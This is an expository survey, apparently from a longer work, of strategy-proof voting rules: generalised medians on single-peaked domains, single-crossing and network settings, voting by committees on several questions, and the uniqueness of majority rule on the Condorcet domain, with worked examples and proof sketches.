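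A rule's results at extreme profiles determine its results at all other profiles. If the members of S all report 0 and everyone else reports 100, the result is a_S. Under anonymity, only the size of S matters, which reduces 2^n numbers to n + 1. Efficiency requires 0 when everyone reports 0 and 100 when everyone reports 100, which leaves n − 1. An observer could therefore recover the fixed points of an unknown rule by testing it at extreme profiles. Under the second rule in the table, the result is 0 when one, two or three members report 100 and the rest report 0, and 100 when four members report 100, so the four fixed points are 0, 0, 0 and 100.

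### Rules that use favourites only

Moulin assumed that the rule uses only the voters' favourites, but some strategy-proof rules use more than that. Suppose only 0 and 100 can win, and the council decides between them by majority vote. This rule is strategy-proof and anonymous, but a member whose favourite is 40 may prefer either 0 or 100, so the favourites do not determine the result.

Weymark showed that, for strategy-proof rules on the single-peaked domain, Moulin's assumption holds exactly when the range has no gaps. Suppose that 20 and 60 can win but nothing between them can, and that every voter's favourite is 40. A strategy-proof rule always picks an option that everyone considers the best of those that can win, so it must pick 20 if everyone prefers 20 to 60, and 60 if everyone prefers 60 to 20. The result therefore depends on more than the voters' favourites, which Moulin's assumption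 rules out.

A strategy-proof rule with full range has no gaps in its range, so it uses only the voters' favourites, and Moulin's assumption that it does so is unnecessary. Such a rule is also efficient, because the result always lies between the lowest and the highest favourite. If some amounts are not feasible, the organiser can leave them off the list and ask each voter for their favourite among the rest. The rule then has full range on the shorter list, so Moulin's theorems apply.

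### Choosing the fixed points

Every set of fixed points amounts to a list of quotas. With n − 1 fixed points, the result is at least z exactly when at least n of the favourites and fixed points are at z or above. If the council uses 0, 0, 0 and 100, one fixed point lies above any z between 0 and 100, so the budget reaches z only if at least four of the five members want z or more. Two members are therefore enough to hold the budget down, which may suit an organisation that regards overspending as worse than underspending. With 40, 40, 40 and 40, 40 works as a status quo that only a unanimous council can change. If all members want more than 40, the budget rises to the lowest of their favourites.

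The points 20, 40, 60 and 80 give a rule whose quota rises with the amount. The result reaches 40 only if at least two members want 40 or more, reaches 60 only if at least three want 60 or more, and exceeds 80 only if all five want more than 80. With honest reports, this rule gives the council 40, the same result that the mean gave after everyone had exaggerated. The results match because, when everyone exaggerates, the mean is 20 times the number of members who report 100, so two members can push it to 40, three to 60 and so on.

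Strategy-proofness, anonymity and efficiency therefore do not single out the ordinary median, so an organiser who wants it needs a further reason. With an odd number of voters, it is the only rule in the family that always elects the majority winner. It is also the only one that both treats the two directions alike and always picks some voter's favourite. Always picking a voter's favourite requires every fixed point to be at an end of the scale, because otherwise some mix of voters at 0 and 100 would make an interior fixed point win. Treating the directions alike then requires half of the fixed points to be at each end. The rule with fixed points at 20, 40, 60 and 80 treats the directions alike but doesn't always pick a voter's favourite, while the rule with 0, 0, 0 and 100 always picks a voter's favourite but favours one direction.

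The organiser must set the fixed points before seeing the ballots. Otherwise, an organiser who knew the five council members' favourite budgets could obtain any budget from 10 to 90 by placing all four fixed points at that value.

### If preferences are not single-peaked

All these rules are strategy-proof if preferences are single-peaked. If voters may have any preferences, dictatorships and constant rules remain strategy-proof, but every other anonymous rule in the family can be manipulated. The anonymous rules differ in how many kinds of preferences let a voter manipulate them. Arribillaga and Massó (2014), in *Comparing Generalized Median Voter Schemes According to their Manipulability*, call one rule at least as manipulable as another if every preference that can give a voter a reason to lie under the second can also do so under the first.

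For anonymous rules with full range, their test needs only the lowest and highest of the n − 1 fixed points. A rule is at least as manipulable as another exactly when the interval between its two points contains the other rule's interval. The ordinary median of three or more voters has fixed points at both ends of the scale, so it belongs to the most manipulable class, as does every other rule in the table with both 0 and 100 among its fixed points. The points 20, 40, 60 and 80 give a less manipulable rule. No full-range rule in the family is less manipulable than one with all n − 1 points in one place, such as the rule that picks the lowest favourite or the one that picks the highest.

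The reason is the range of results that are possible when a voter reports honestly. Suppose one member's favourite is 60 but the member prefers 90 to 70, which is not single-peaked. Under the ordinary median, if the others report 10, 70, 90 and 95, an honest report gives 70 and a report of 95 gives 90, so the member gains by lying. With all four fixed points at 40, an honest report from this member always gives a result between 40 and 60. If the result is below 60, a higher report cannot raise it. The member's preference between 70 and 90 therefore never matters.

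This measure counts preferences but does not show how often a voter with such preferences would face reports that make lying profitable. Moving the fixed points inwards can also make the rule inefficient. If every member considers 40 the worst possible budget but their favourites lie on both sides of it, the rule with all fixed points at 40 still picks 40. Arribillaga and Massó note that, once any preferences may occur, only the rules with every fixed point at an end of the scale remain efficient. Among these, the rules that pick the lowest or highest favourite are less manipulable than the ordinary median, but they let a single voter keep the result low or high, respectively. They are also manipulable on the Condorcet domain, so they are no substitute for majority rule there.

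### Preferences that depend on distance

An organiser may be willing to assume more than single-peakedness. *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2011) assumes that each voter prefers whichever option is nearer to their favourite. A single-peaked voter who wants a budget of 30 may prefer 60 to 20, perhaps because too small a budget would be useless. Under the symmetric assumption, that voter must prefer 20. Each voter's favourite then determines their whole preference, so voters have fewer reasons to lie and more rules are strategy-proof.

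The additional rules are generalised medians with jumps. Suppose a council cannot choose any amount strictly between 20 and 60. It computes the ordinary median of the members' favourite amounts and, if that falls in the gap, chooses 20 when the median is 40 or less and 60 otherwise. If the five favourites are 10, 20, 30, 60 and 90, the median is 30, so the council chooses 20. No member can gain by lying, since those with favourites below 40 prefer 20 to 60 and those with favourites above 40 prefer 60 to 20.

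The jump must occur exactly halfway across the gap. If it occurred at 50, a member who wanted 45 could receive 20 although 60 is nearer, and might get 60 by reporting falsely. No fixed point may lie inside the gap. When the median is exactly 40, the rule may use the other reports to choose between 20 and 60, but moving some favourites to the right must never change the result from 60 to 20. Massó and Moreno de Barreda proved that the strategy-proof rules on this domain are exactly the generalised medians with any number of such jumps, including none.

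These rules depend heavily on symmetry. If the member who wants 30 in fact prefers 60 to 20, they gain by reporting 50, which raises the median to 50 and the result to 60. An organiser who knows only that preferences are single-peaked would do better to ask members for their favourites among the feasible amounts. Symmetry also allows no new rules with full range, since every additional rule leaves a gap in its range. Border and Jordan had already shown that the full-range rules under symmetry are the same generalised medians.

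### Ordering the rankings instead of the options

Single-crossing preferences require a different construction because the voters are ordered, rather than the options. Puppe and Slinko give an example with seven rankings: a b c d, a b d c, b a d c, b d a c, d b a c, d b c a and d c b a. Each pair of options switches order once along the list. The rankings are not single-peaked on any line, since a, c and d each come last in at least one ranking. An organiser can still treat the list as a line, take the median of the reported rankings, and choose its top option.

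Suppose this gives x, and a voter whose ranking comes before the median in the list can change the result to y. The voter can only move the median later in the list, to a ranking with y on top. The old median has x above y, and the new one has y above x. Since x and y switch order only once along the list, every ranking before the old median also has x above y, including the voter's own. The change therefore makes this voter worse off. The same proof works if the organiser adds fixed rankings from the list, like the fixed points in Moulin's rules. Under such a rule, c can never win with the seven rankings above, because it is not at the top of any of them.

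Alejandro Saporiti characterised the anonymous strategy-proof rules for single-crossing preferences in 2009. Puppe and Slinko report that his rules are exactly those their construction produces when it treats voters equally. An earlier paper, Saporiti and Tohmé's *Single-Crossing, Strategic Voting and the Median Choice Rule*, showed that with an odd number of voters, the median of their favourites is strategy-proof and group-strategy-proof, and remains so if some options drop out.

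With a fixed list of rankings, the domain is a product set, whereas Saporiti and Tohmé restrict the whole profile. They propose putting the rule into practice by having voters elect one of themselves to pick the policy.

Puppe and Slinko extended the construction to sets of rankings that never produce a majority cycle. They consider closed sets, meaning that the majority ranking of any odd number of permitted ballots is itself on the permitted list. For each ordered pair x, y, the organiser decides which groups of voters are large or important enough to place x above y. Two conditions keep these decisions compatible:

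- A group can place x above y exactly when the voters outside it cannot place y above x.
- If every permitted ranking with x above y also has z above w, any group that can place x above y can also place z above w.

For each profile, these decisions produce one permitted ranking, and its top option wins. In one example, five voters choose among a, b and c, and none ranks b last. The organiser could rank a above b if at least four voters do, a above c if at least three do, and b above c if at least two do. Then a or c wins if at least four voters rank it first, and b wins otherwise. This is the generalised median on the line a–b–c with one fixed point at a, two at b and one at c.

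The rule is strategy-proof because a voter who prefers x to y never helps x against y by ranking y above x. If a lie by this voter changed the winner from y to x, the collective ranking after the lie would place x above y. The collective ranking would then also have placed x above y under an honest report, so y could not have won. Majority rule is therefore one of many strategy-proof rules on such sets. In 2018 Puppe and Slinko left open whether their construction yields every anonymous strategy-proof rule on all closed sets, as it does for single-crossing preferences.

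### Roads that branch or form a ring

A town may want to place a library on its road network. Schummer and Vohra (2001), in *Strategy-proof Location on a Network*, assume that each resident has a favourite location and prefers locations closer to it by road. If the network is a tree, meaning that it has no loops, many rules with full range are strategy-proof. When all the favourites lie along one path, such a rule works like one of Moulin's rules on that path.

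The rules for different paths must agree where the paths overlap. Suppose three roads lead from a junction h to x, y and z. The organiser picks the favourite nearest to x on the path from x to y, and the favourite nearest to y on the path from z to y. If all the residents live between h and y, the first rule picks the favourite nearest to h and the second picks the favourite nearest to y, so the two rules conflict. The ordinary median has no such conflict. If one resident lives at the far end of each road, the median on every path is the junction, so the library goes there. Schummer and Vohra proved that the strategy-proof rules with full range on a tree are exactly the consistent families of Moulin's rules.

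On a ring, every strategy-proof rule with full range is a dictatorship. An example of a ring is a twelve-hour clock face from which voters choose a meeting time, each preferring times closer to their favourite around the face. Schummer and Vohra first show that such a rule must pick some voter's favourite if all the favourites lie on the ring. Suppose that three voters want 12:00, 4:00 and 8:00, and the rule picks 12:00. If the first voter's favourite changes to 11:00, the rule must pick 11:00, 4:00 or 8:00. It can't pick 4:00 or 8:00, which are five and three hours from 11:00, because the voter could then report 12:00 and get a result only one hour away. So it must pick 11:00. By the same reasoning, if this voter's favourite moves to 10:00 and then to 9:30, the result must move with it.

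If the second voter now reports 9:00 instead of 4:00, the result must stay at 9:30. Otherwise it would become 9:00 or 8:00, which are both nearer to 4:00, and a voter who truly wanted 4:00 would have gained by lying. So the first voter gets their choice even though both others want an earlier time. A mirror-image argument, in which the first voter moves towards 4:00, shows that the same happens when both others want a later time. Schummer and Vohra prove that the same voter must then get their choice on every short stretch of the ring, which makes that voter a dictator, and they extend the result to any number of voters.

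If a network has both rings and dead-end roads, one resident decides whenever that resident's favourite lies on a ring or on a road between rings. Otherwise, the chosen point must lie between that resident's favourite and the rings. With one ring and one dead-end road, for example, the library can go to the point on the ring nearest the first resident's favourite if at least one resident's favourite is on the ring. If all the favourites are on the dead-end road, it can go to the favourite nearest the ring. This rule is strategy-proof and has full range, and the first resident is not a dictator over the whole network.

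### Voters who want to be far away

People want some facilities, such as a waste plant, to be as far away as possible. A voter has *single-dipped* preferences if there is a worst point on the line and options get better the further they are from it on either side. On the line a–b–c, the single-dipped rankings are a b c, a c b, c a b and c b a, so b never comes first. A majority vote between a and c is strategy-proof here, but a rule under which any of the three options can win is not.

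Two voters are enough to show why. A voter who ranks b last must be unable to prevent b from winning wherever it wins, so if b wins anywhere, it also wins when one voter reports a b c and the other c b a. Suppose the first voter switches to a c b:

- The result cannot become a, because a voter who truly held a b c would then gain by making this switch.
- It cannot remain b, because the voter who now ranks b last could not change it by any report. Then b would win even if both reported c b a, although a strategy-proof rule under which c can win must pick c there.
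- The result is therefore c.

By the same reasoning, if only the second voter switches, to c a b, the result is a. If both switch, the result must be c, because c won when only the first voter had switched and is still the second voter's favourite. The same argument with the voters swapped shows that the result must also be a. They cannot both win, so b never wins.

Mixed preferences are harder still to handle if the organiser does not know which voters have a peak and which have a dip. With three options, the four single-peaked rankings and the four single-dipped ones together include all six possible rankings, so any voter may hold any ranking. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the only strategy-proof rules under which every option can win are then dictatorships. On a longer line, any strategy-proof rule under which exactly three options can win is also a dictatorship, because how voters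 rank the other options cannot affect the outcome.

Knowing each voter's type can make a better rule possible. Suppose the organiser knows that the first voter has single-peaked preferences on a–b–c and the second has single-dipped ones. If the first voter's favourite is b, then b wins. If it is a, the second voter chooses between a and b, and if it is c, the second voter chooses between b and c. The first voter never gains by lying, because an honest report elects either their favourite or the option next to it, and when it elects the neighbouring option, no false report would elect the favourite instead. The second voter never gains by lying either, because they choose between at most two options. The rule has full range and no dictator, but it would not be safe from manipulation if the voters declared their own types.

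## Choosing a rule for several questions at once

A council that sets several budgets or votes on several bills is choosing a combination of answers. If voters' preferences on each question do not depend on the answers to the others, many strategy-proof rules exist, and every one with full range decides each question separately. Such a rule can pick a combination even when every voter prefers the same alternative to it. Separate decisions can also produce a combination that is impossible to carry out.

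### Separable preferences

A string of ones and zeros can represent a combination of answers to yes-or-no questions, with 110 meaning yes to the first two questions and no to the third. A voter's preferences are *separable* if the answer they want to each question doesn't depend on the other answers. The simplest separable preferences are additive, meaning that the voter gives each question a weight and ranks combinations by the total weight of the questions answered the way they want.

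Preferences are not separable if two projects are useful only together. Suppose three voters decide by majority whether to build a bridge and, separately, whether to build its access road. One voter most prefers building both, then neither, then only the bridge, then only the road. If the other two both reject the bridge and disagree about the road, an honest vote for both projects results in only the road being built, which is this voter's worst outcome. If the voter instead rejects the road, neither project is built, so the voter gains by lying.

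In 1993, Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti extended single-peakedness to several numerical questions. Their condition uses the smallest box, with sides parallel to the axes, that contains both a voter's favourite combination and any other combination z. The voter must prefer every other point in the box to z. For example, a voter who wants 50 for parks and 30 for roads must prefer (60, 30) to (60, 20), because (60, 30) is at least as close to the favourite on both items. The voter may rank (60, 30) and (50, 20) either way. With one question, the condition is ordinary single-peakedness, and with yes-or-no questions it is the same as separability, as Nehring and Puppe point out in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice*.

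### Why each question needs its own vote

Under this assumption, taking the median of the voters' favourites on each question is strategy-proof. As on a single line, a voter who lies either leaves each median unchanged or pushes it further from their favourite. The honest result therefore lies in the box between the voter's favourite and any result they could get by lying, so they like the honest result at least as much. Moulin's other generalised medians are also strategy-proof here, and different questions may use different ones.

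Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, proved that these are the only strategy-proof rules with full range when any point in a space of several dimensions can win and voters have separable preferences that decline along every straight line from the favourite. Such a rule decides each question using only the voters' favourite positions on that question. Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti proved the corresponding result for choices from a grid.

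*Voting by Committees* (Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou, 1991) gives the counterpart for yes-or-no questions. Each question has a list of winning coalitions, and a winning coalition still wins if more voters join it. The answer is yes exactly when the voters who want yes include a winning coalition. A yes might need a simple majority on one question, a two-thirds majority on another, and the treasurer's consent on another. When preferences are separable, these are exactly the strategy-proof rules with full range.

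Winning coalitions can also depend on voters' shares, as in a one-dimensional case that Border and Jordan describe. Under a procedure adopted in 1954, the oil companies of the Iranian Consortium each voted for a total annual output. The result was the highest level supported by companies whose shares totaled at least 70%.

A strategy-proof rule that uses only voters' favourites cannot let a voter's answer to one yes-or-no question affect the outcome of another. Suppose a voter votes yes to a library, and the library goes ahead after one of their two possible votes on a car park but not after the other. If their honest car park vote would block the library, and they care far more about the library than the car park, they gain by switching that vote. The same argument applies to a voter who opposes the library, if their car park vote changes whether it goes ahead.

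Even small departures from separability can be fatal. Border and Jordan showed that if voters may have quadratic preferences with slight interactions between questions, only dictatorship is strategy-proof among the rules with full range. Suppose that a voter wants 50 for parks (x) and 50 for playgrounds (y), and tries to minimise

(x − 50)² + (y − 50)² + 0.4(x − 50)(y − 50).

The last term means that if parks get too much, the voter would rather spend a little less on playgrounds. Two other voters report (60, 30) and (60, 70). If the voter reports honestly, the medians are 60 and 50, and the voter's loss is 100. If the voter reports 48 for playgrounds, the medians are 60 and 48, and the loss falls to 96.

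### A result that every voter would reject

Suppose three voters want 110, 101 and 011. Two of the three say yes to each question, so question-by-question majority gives 111. Suppose each voter puts weight 3 on the question where they want 0 and weight 1 on each of the others. The table shows each voter's total weight on the questions where the outcome matches what they want.

| Combination | Voter who wants 110 | Voter who wants 101 | Voter who wants 011 |
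|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 000 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 110 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

All three voters prefer 000 to 111, so the majority result is inefficient. If every question instead had weight 1, 111 would score 2 for each voter and 000 would score 1, so all three would prefer 111. The voters' favourites are the same in both cases, so a strategy-proof rule with full range must give the same result in both. Such a rule cannot use the voters' weights, so asking for them doesn't help.

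Changing the quota doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose each voter gives the questions equal weight. If one supporter is enough for a yes, voters who want 100, 010 and 001 get 111, although all of them prefer 000. If a yes needs unanimity, voters who want 110, 101 and 011 get 000, although all of them prefer 111. *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Voting Rules for Separable Weak Orderings* (Ju, 2001) reports a proof by Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou that with three or more questions, only the dictatorial rules in their family are efficient.

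With two questions and an odd number of voters, majority voting is efficient because the majorities behind the two answers must share a voter, and that voter gets exactly what they wanted. With three questions, the three majorities need not share a voter, and in the example they don't.

The three voters could also agree to submit 000, which would make all of them better off. No voter could gain by breaking the agreement on their own, because the other two ballots decide every question. So question-by-question majority is strategy-proof but not group-strategy-proof, whereas the generalised medians on a single line are both.

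This example has no majority winner. 000 beats 111 by three votes to none, 111 beats 110 by two to one, 110 beats 100 by two to one, and 100 beats 000 by two to one. The four remaining combinations lose in the same way as 110 or 100. Separability therefore makes voting on each question strategy-proof, but it does not guarantee that some combination beats all the others.

### When some combinations are infeasible

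If a council can afford exactly two of three projects, the feasible combinations are 110, 101 and 011. When each combination has one supporter, every project has majority support, so question-by-question majority gives 111, which the council cannot afford. Separate votes can work with other constraints. Suppose a cycle lane is possible only on a new bridge, so 00, 10 and 11 are feasible. Everyone who wants the lane also wants the bridge, so if a majority supports the lane, a majority also supports the bridge.

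Nehring and Puppe found the general condition for separate votes to give a feasible result. It uses *critical families*, which are sets of answers that cannot all hold together but become compatible if any one is dropped. In the bridge example, "no bridge" and "yes to the lane" form a critical family. The condition, called the *intersection property*, is that however one picks a winning coalition for each answer in a critical family, these coalitions have at least one voter in common.

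If the property holds, winning coalitions for the answers in a critical family always share a voter. Separate votes could produce all of those answers only if that voter wanted them all, which is impossible because every voter's favourite is feasible. If the property fails, there are winning coalitions, one for each answer, with no voter in common, so each voter is missing from at least one of them. Each voter can then have a feasible favourite that includes every answer in the family except one whose coalition they do not belong to. With these favourites, every answer in the family has the support of its winning coalition, so the result is infeasible.

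Under majority voting with an odd number of voters, any two winning coalitions overlap, but three may have no voter in common. Majority voting on each question is therefore guaranteed to give a feasible result exactly when every critical family has only two members. Nehring and Puppe show that this condition holds when the feasible combinations form a *median space*. In a median space, for any three feasible combinations, there is a feasible combination, possibly one of the three, that lies between each pair. On yes-or-no questions, this combination, called the median, gives the answer shared by at least two of the three on each question.

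The median of 00, 10 and 11 is 10, which is feasible. The median of 110, 101 and 011 would have to be 111, which is not one of them, so these three combinations are not a median space. Lines, trees and the set of all combinations of yes-or-no answers are median spaces. The impossibility results for rings fit this pattern, since a ring is not a median space unless it has exactly four points.

If all voters count equally, each question has a quota, the number of votes needed for a yes, and the intersection property becomes a set of inequalities on the quotas:

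| Feasible combinations | Answers that clash | Possible quotas |
|---|---|---|
| All | None | Any |
| The lane only with the bridge | No bridge, yes to the lane | The lane's quota is at least as high as the bridge's |
| At most two of three projects | Three yeses | The quotas add up to more than twice the number of voters |
| Exactly two of three projects | Three yeses, or any two noes | None |

With three voters and at most two projects, the organiser can require unanimity for every project, or unanimity for one project and two votes for each of the others. With nine voters, requiring seven votes for every project works. These quotas make it harder to approve a project than to reject it, and some bias of this kind is unavoidable. Nehring and Puppe proved that a strategy-proof rule with full range that is neutral and not dictatorial exists only on a median space, and only with at least three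 voters.

When exactly two of three projects must go ahead, no feasible combination lies between the other two. Every ranking of the three combinations then counts as single-peaked, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies, and the only strategy-proof rules under which each combination can win are dictatorships.

*Strategy-Proof Voting on Compact Ranges* (Barberà, Massó and Serizawa, 1998) studies feasible sets that are regions of a space, such as all pairs of budgets that total at most 8 million. Suppose that three voters want (5, 2), (4, 2) and (2, 5). A rule that picks the median for the first budget and the highest amount for the second gives (4, 5), which costs 9 million. Taking the median for both gives (4, 2). Medians always fit this constraint because at least two of the three voters want the median or more on each budget, so at least one voter wants the median or more on both.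 That voter's favourite is affordable, so the medians are too.

If m budgets share one limit and each has the same quota, that quota must exceed (m − 1)/m of the voters, which is more than half for two budgets and more than 90% for ten. Alternatively, a rule can use any generalised medians within a chosen box of affordable combinations and require unanimity to choose a combination outside it. Barberà and colleagues conclude that for almost any region of this kind some non-dictatorial rule is strategy-proof, though it may give one voter a great deal of power.

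All these results assume that each voter's ideal combination is feasible. Suppose that a voter values three projects at 3, 2 and 1 and would like all of them, but the council can afford at most two and requires unanimity for each. The voter's best affordable combination is 110. If the other two voters report 101, reporting 110 honestly leads to the outcome 100, worth 3 to the voter, while reporting 101 leads to 101, worth 4.

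The problem is worse if money left over from some budgets pays for another good. Nehring and Puppe consider voters who divide a fixed sum among several public goods and always want more of each. A voter values each good separately and adds up the values, and each further unit of a good is worth no more than the last. With three or more goods, how much a voter wants to spend on roads depends on how much has gone to parks, because spending on parks leaves less for everything else. The only strategy-proof rules with full range are then dictatorships.

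When every set of objects is feasible, the same rules are strategy-proof whether preferences are additive or only separable. Barbera, Masso and Neme (2000) found in *Voting by Committees Under Constraints* that when some sets are infeasible, additive preferences may allow substantially more strategy-proof rules than separable preferences in general.

### How far preferences may depart from the assumption

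Barberà, Massó and Neme (1999), in *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes*, start from a given rule and identify every preference that never gives a voter a reason to lie. They assume that each possible result is the favourite under some permitted preference. If the rule is the ordinary median on every question, the number of voters is odd and at least three, and all combinations are feasible, then any preference that is not multidimensionally single-peaked gives a voter a reason to lie at some profile.

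Rules that limit the possible results of an honest report allow more preferences. In one example, two voters choose a level from 1 to 4. Level 4 wins only if both voters want it. Otherwise the result is the higher of the two favourites, but never more than 3. A voter who wants 4 and says so always gets 3 or 4. The rule can allow this voter to have the ranking 4 3 1 2, even though it is not single-peaked, because 1 and 2 are both worse for the voter than any result of an honest report.

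The ranking 4 1 2 3 is not safe. If the other voter wants 1, an honest report gives 3, while reporting 1 gives 1, which this voter prefers. An earlier condition by Shigehiro Serizawa allowed this ranking because it mostly restricted comparisons among results possible after an honest report. Barberà and colleagues show that the voter must also prefer those results to the ones a lie could produce. More precisely, if a result possible after an honest report lies in the box between the voter's favourite and some other result, the voter must prefer it to that other result. The condition does not apply if this voter's vote could never help move the outcome from one of the two results to the other.

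The range of permitted preferences is especially wide when power is unequal. Suppose one voter alone sets the parks budget and another alone sets the roads budget. The only condition on the first voter's preferences is that their favourite parks budget is the same whatever the roads budget is. They may rank the other parks budgets in any order, and that order may change with the roads budget.

For yes-or-no questions, Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou showed that voting by committees with a suitably fair distribution of power stops being strategy-proof if any preferences beyond the separable ones are allowed. Their result covers strict rankings, and Ju extended it to voters who may be indifferent on some questions. Ju considers rules that depend only on whether each voter wants a yes, wants a no or is indifferent on each question, and that ignore voters on questions where they are indifferent.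 Such a rule is strategy-proof exactly when it decides each question by who is for and who is against, and extra supporters or fewer opponents never turn a yes into a no. One such rule accepts a bill if more voters support it than oppose it.

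## Choosing a rule when every profile has a majority winner

Generalised medians and question-by-question voting rely on preferences that fit a line, a tree or a set of separate questions. Real ballots rarely have so much structure, yet nearly every public election has a majority winner. An organiser may therefore prefer to assume only that a majority winner exists. The profiles that satisfy this assumption form the Condorcet domain, and majority rule is strategy-proof on it. In *A strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, Campbell and Kelly (2003) proved that if the number of voters is odd, majority rule is the only strategy-proof rule on this domain with full range and no dictator.

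### Why no group can manipulate majority rule

Suppose that x is the majority winner when everyone reports honestly, but every member of some group prefers y. More than half of the electorate prefers x to y. None of these voters belongs to the group, so their ballots stay the same when the group lies, and x still beats y. The same holds for every other alternative that the whole group prefers to x, so any majority winner that results from the lie cannot make all the group's members better off. Majority rule is therefore group-strategy-proof, and also strategy-proof, because a single voter is a group of one.

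Under majority rule, voters can change the result by misreporting their preferences, but not in their own favour. For example, suppose two voters rank a b c, one ranks b a c and two rank c b a. The majority winner is b, which beats each of the others by three votes to two. The two supporters of c cannot elect c, because the other three voters all prefer b to c. If the two report c a b instead, the winner changes to a, their last choice.

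The proof works only if the false profile also has a majority winner. If it has none, for instance because the lie creates a majority cycle, the organiser must choose the winner by some other method, which might pick y even though x beats y. Campbell and Kelly stress this condition, although they regard the rest of the argument as common knowledge in the field and call it "the folk theorem".

The argument works whether the number of voters is odd or even. It also works on any part of the Condorcet domain, because a smaller domain only removes possible manipulations.

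### The uniqueness theorem

Campbell and Kelly's Theorem 1 concerns rules that pick a winner at every profile in the Condorcet domain. Such a rule, if strategy-proof, must be majority rule under these conditions:

- The number of voters is odd and greater than one.
- There are at least three alternatives, and finitely many.
- Every voter ranks the alternatives strictly, without ties.
- The rule has full range.
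- The rule has no dictator.

With only two alternatives, a and b, a rule that picks b only if two thirds of the voters support it is also strategy-proof. The same rule is strategy-proof when there are more alternatives, but the others can never win, which is why full range matters. *Parity dependence of a majority rule characterization on the Condorcet domain* (Merrill, 2011) showed that the theorem is false for an even number of voters. Campbell and Kelly did not know whether it still holds if voters may be indifferent between alternatives. They note that the proof needs less than full range. If some alternatives can never win, the theorem applies to the rest, provided there are at least three of them and every profile has a majority winner among them.

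None of these conditions requires the rule to treat voters or alternatives equally. May's theorem on two alternatives assumes both kinds of equality, but here they follow from strategy-proofness. An organiser who wants to favour the status quo, or give the chair extra influence short of dictatorship, therefore has to accept some manipulation.

A rule that protects a status quo can reward lying. For example, three voters might face a status quo s and two proposals, b and c, under a rule that picks the majority winner if all three prefer it to s, and otherwise keeps s. Two voters rank the options b c s, and the third ranks them c s b. The majority winner is b, but the third voter prefers s to b, so s stays. If one of the first two voters reports c b s instead, c becomes the majority winner, and it is chosen because every ballot ranks it above s. The voter who lied gains, because they prefer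 c to s. If the options lie on a line, an organiser could protect the status quo without this problem by placing all the fixed points at s.

The theorem also covers ranked-choice voting. If two voters rank the candidates a b c, one ranks them b a c and two rank them c b a, this rule eliminates b, which has the fewest first places, and then elects a by three votes to two. If one supporter of c reports b c a instead, the rule eliminates c first and elects b, which this voter prefers to a. The majority winner is b in both profiles, so both belong to the Condorcet domain. The theorem does not measure how often such profiles occur, so ranked-choice voting may still give voters few chances to gain by lying in practice.

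Campbell and Kelly give another example, in which three members of a larger electorate decide for everyone by majority rule among themselves. This rule is strategy-proof as long as the three have a majority winner. But the whole electorate can have a majority winner when the three do not. Suppose the three rank the alternatives a b c, b c a and c a b, while two other voters rank a first. Then a is the majority winner among all five voters, but majority rule among the three produces a cycle.

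Whatever the rule picks at this profile, some committee member can gain by misreporting. If it picks a, the member with ranking b c a gets their last choice. This member can report c b a, which puts their second choice, c, first on two of the committee's three ballots, so c wins. If the rule picks b or c, the member who ranks that alternative last can make their second choice win in the same way. In all three cases, a remains the majority winner among the five voters after the misreport, so the new profile is still in the Condorcet domain. The committee's rule therefore has no strategy-proof extension to the whole domain.

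### The proof in three steps

The proof changes one ballot at a time, like the proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, and relies on the same two facts about strategy-proof rules. A winning alternative still wins if a voter switches to a ranking with it on top, and it still wins if a voter who ranks it last switches to any other ranking.

The difficulty is that every profile along the way must have a majority winner. Campbell and Kelly often ensure this by using profiles in which more than half of the voters share a favourite.

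The first step shows that x wins whenever everyone ranks it first. Because the rule has full range, x wins at some profile. If x is also the majority winner there, the voters can switch one at a time to rankings with x on top. After each switch, x is still the majority winner, so the profile stays in the domain and x keeps winning.

If y is the majority winner at that profile instead, the voters switch to rankings with x first and y second, beginning with those who already prefer x to y. While fewer than half have switched, y remains the majority winner, because a majority still prefers y to x and the switches can only help y against the alternatives other than x. Once more than half have switched, x is the majority winner. The number of voters is odd, so exactly half can never have switched. The profile therefore never leaves the domain, and the rule chooses x throughout. Once x is first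 on every ballot, the voters can reorder the other alternatives without changing the result.

The second step shows that x wins whenever more than half of the voters rank it first, unless the rule has a dictator. The case of three voters and three alternatives shows the main idea. Suppose the first two voters rank x first, but y wins. The third voter must prefer y to x, since otherwise, by the first step, they could make x win by ranking it first. Let this voter switch to the ranking y x z, which leaves y as the winner.

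Now the first two voters switch to the ranking x z y, one after the other. The winner cannot become x, because the voter who just switched would have gained by lying. It cannot become z either, because the third voter prefers x to z and could get x by putting it first. So y wins even though two of the three voters rank it last.

If the first two ballots stay at x z y, the third voter can report any ranking without leaving the domain, because x is first on two ballots. This voter can get y, and can get x by putting it first. They can also get z by reporting z y x. The result of that report must be z or y, since y is available to them. Suppose it were y. The first two voters rank y last, so y would still win if they switched to rankings with z on top. But all three voters would then rank z first, and the first step requires z to win in that case.

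The third voter can therefore make any alternative win against these two ballots by ranking it first. This power does not depend on those ballots. When the third voter reports z x y, z wins. If the other two switch to x y z, y cannot win, because the third voter ranks it last and could get x by putting x first. Nor can x win, because a voter who truly ranks x z y would then gain by making the switch. So z wins although both of the others rank it last. Changing the ballots further, in an order that always leaves a majority winner, extends the third voter's power to every alternative and every profile in the domain, which makes this voter a dictator.

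With more voters, the second step starts from unanimity and shows that n − 1 first places are enough to win, then n − 2, and so on down to a bare majority. At each stage, there may be several voters who do not rank x first. The Condorcet domain excludes majority cycles only in the electorate as a whole, so these voters can submit any rankings while the supporters of x, who form a majority, keep their ballots fixed. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, one of them is then a dictator as long as the supporters' ballots stay fixed, and the rest of the argument extends that power as before.

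The third step covers majority winners that fewer than half of the voters rank first. For example, if the ballots are a b c, b a c and c b a, the majority winner is b, which has only one first place. If a won, the third voter, who prefers b to a, could put b first. Then b would have two first places and would win by the second step. If c won, the first voter could gain in the same way, so a strategy-proof rule must choose b.

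In general, suppose x is the majority winner but the rule elects y. A majority prefers x to y, and fewer than half of the voters rank x first, so some voter prefers x to y without ranking x first. If this voter moves x to first place, x remains the majority winner and has one more first-place vote. The proof covers profiles in decreasing order of x's first-place votes, so x is already known to win at the new profile, and the voter would gain by lying.

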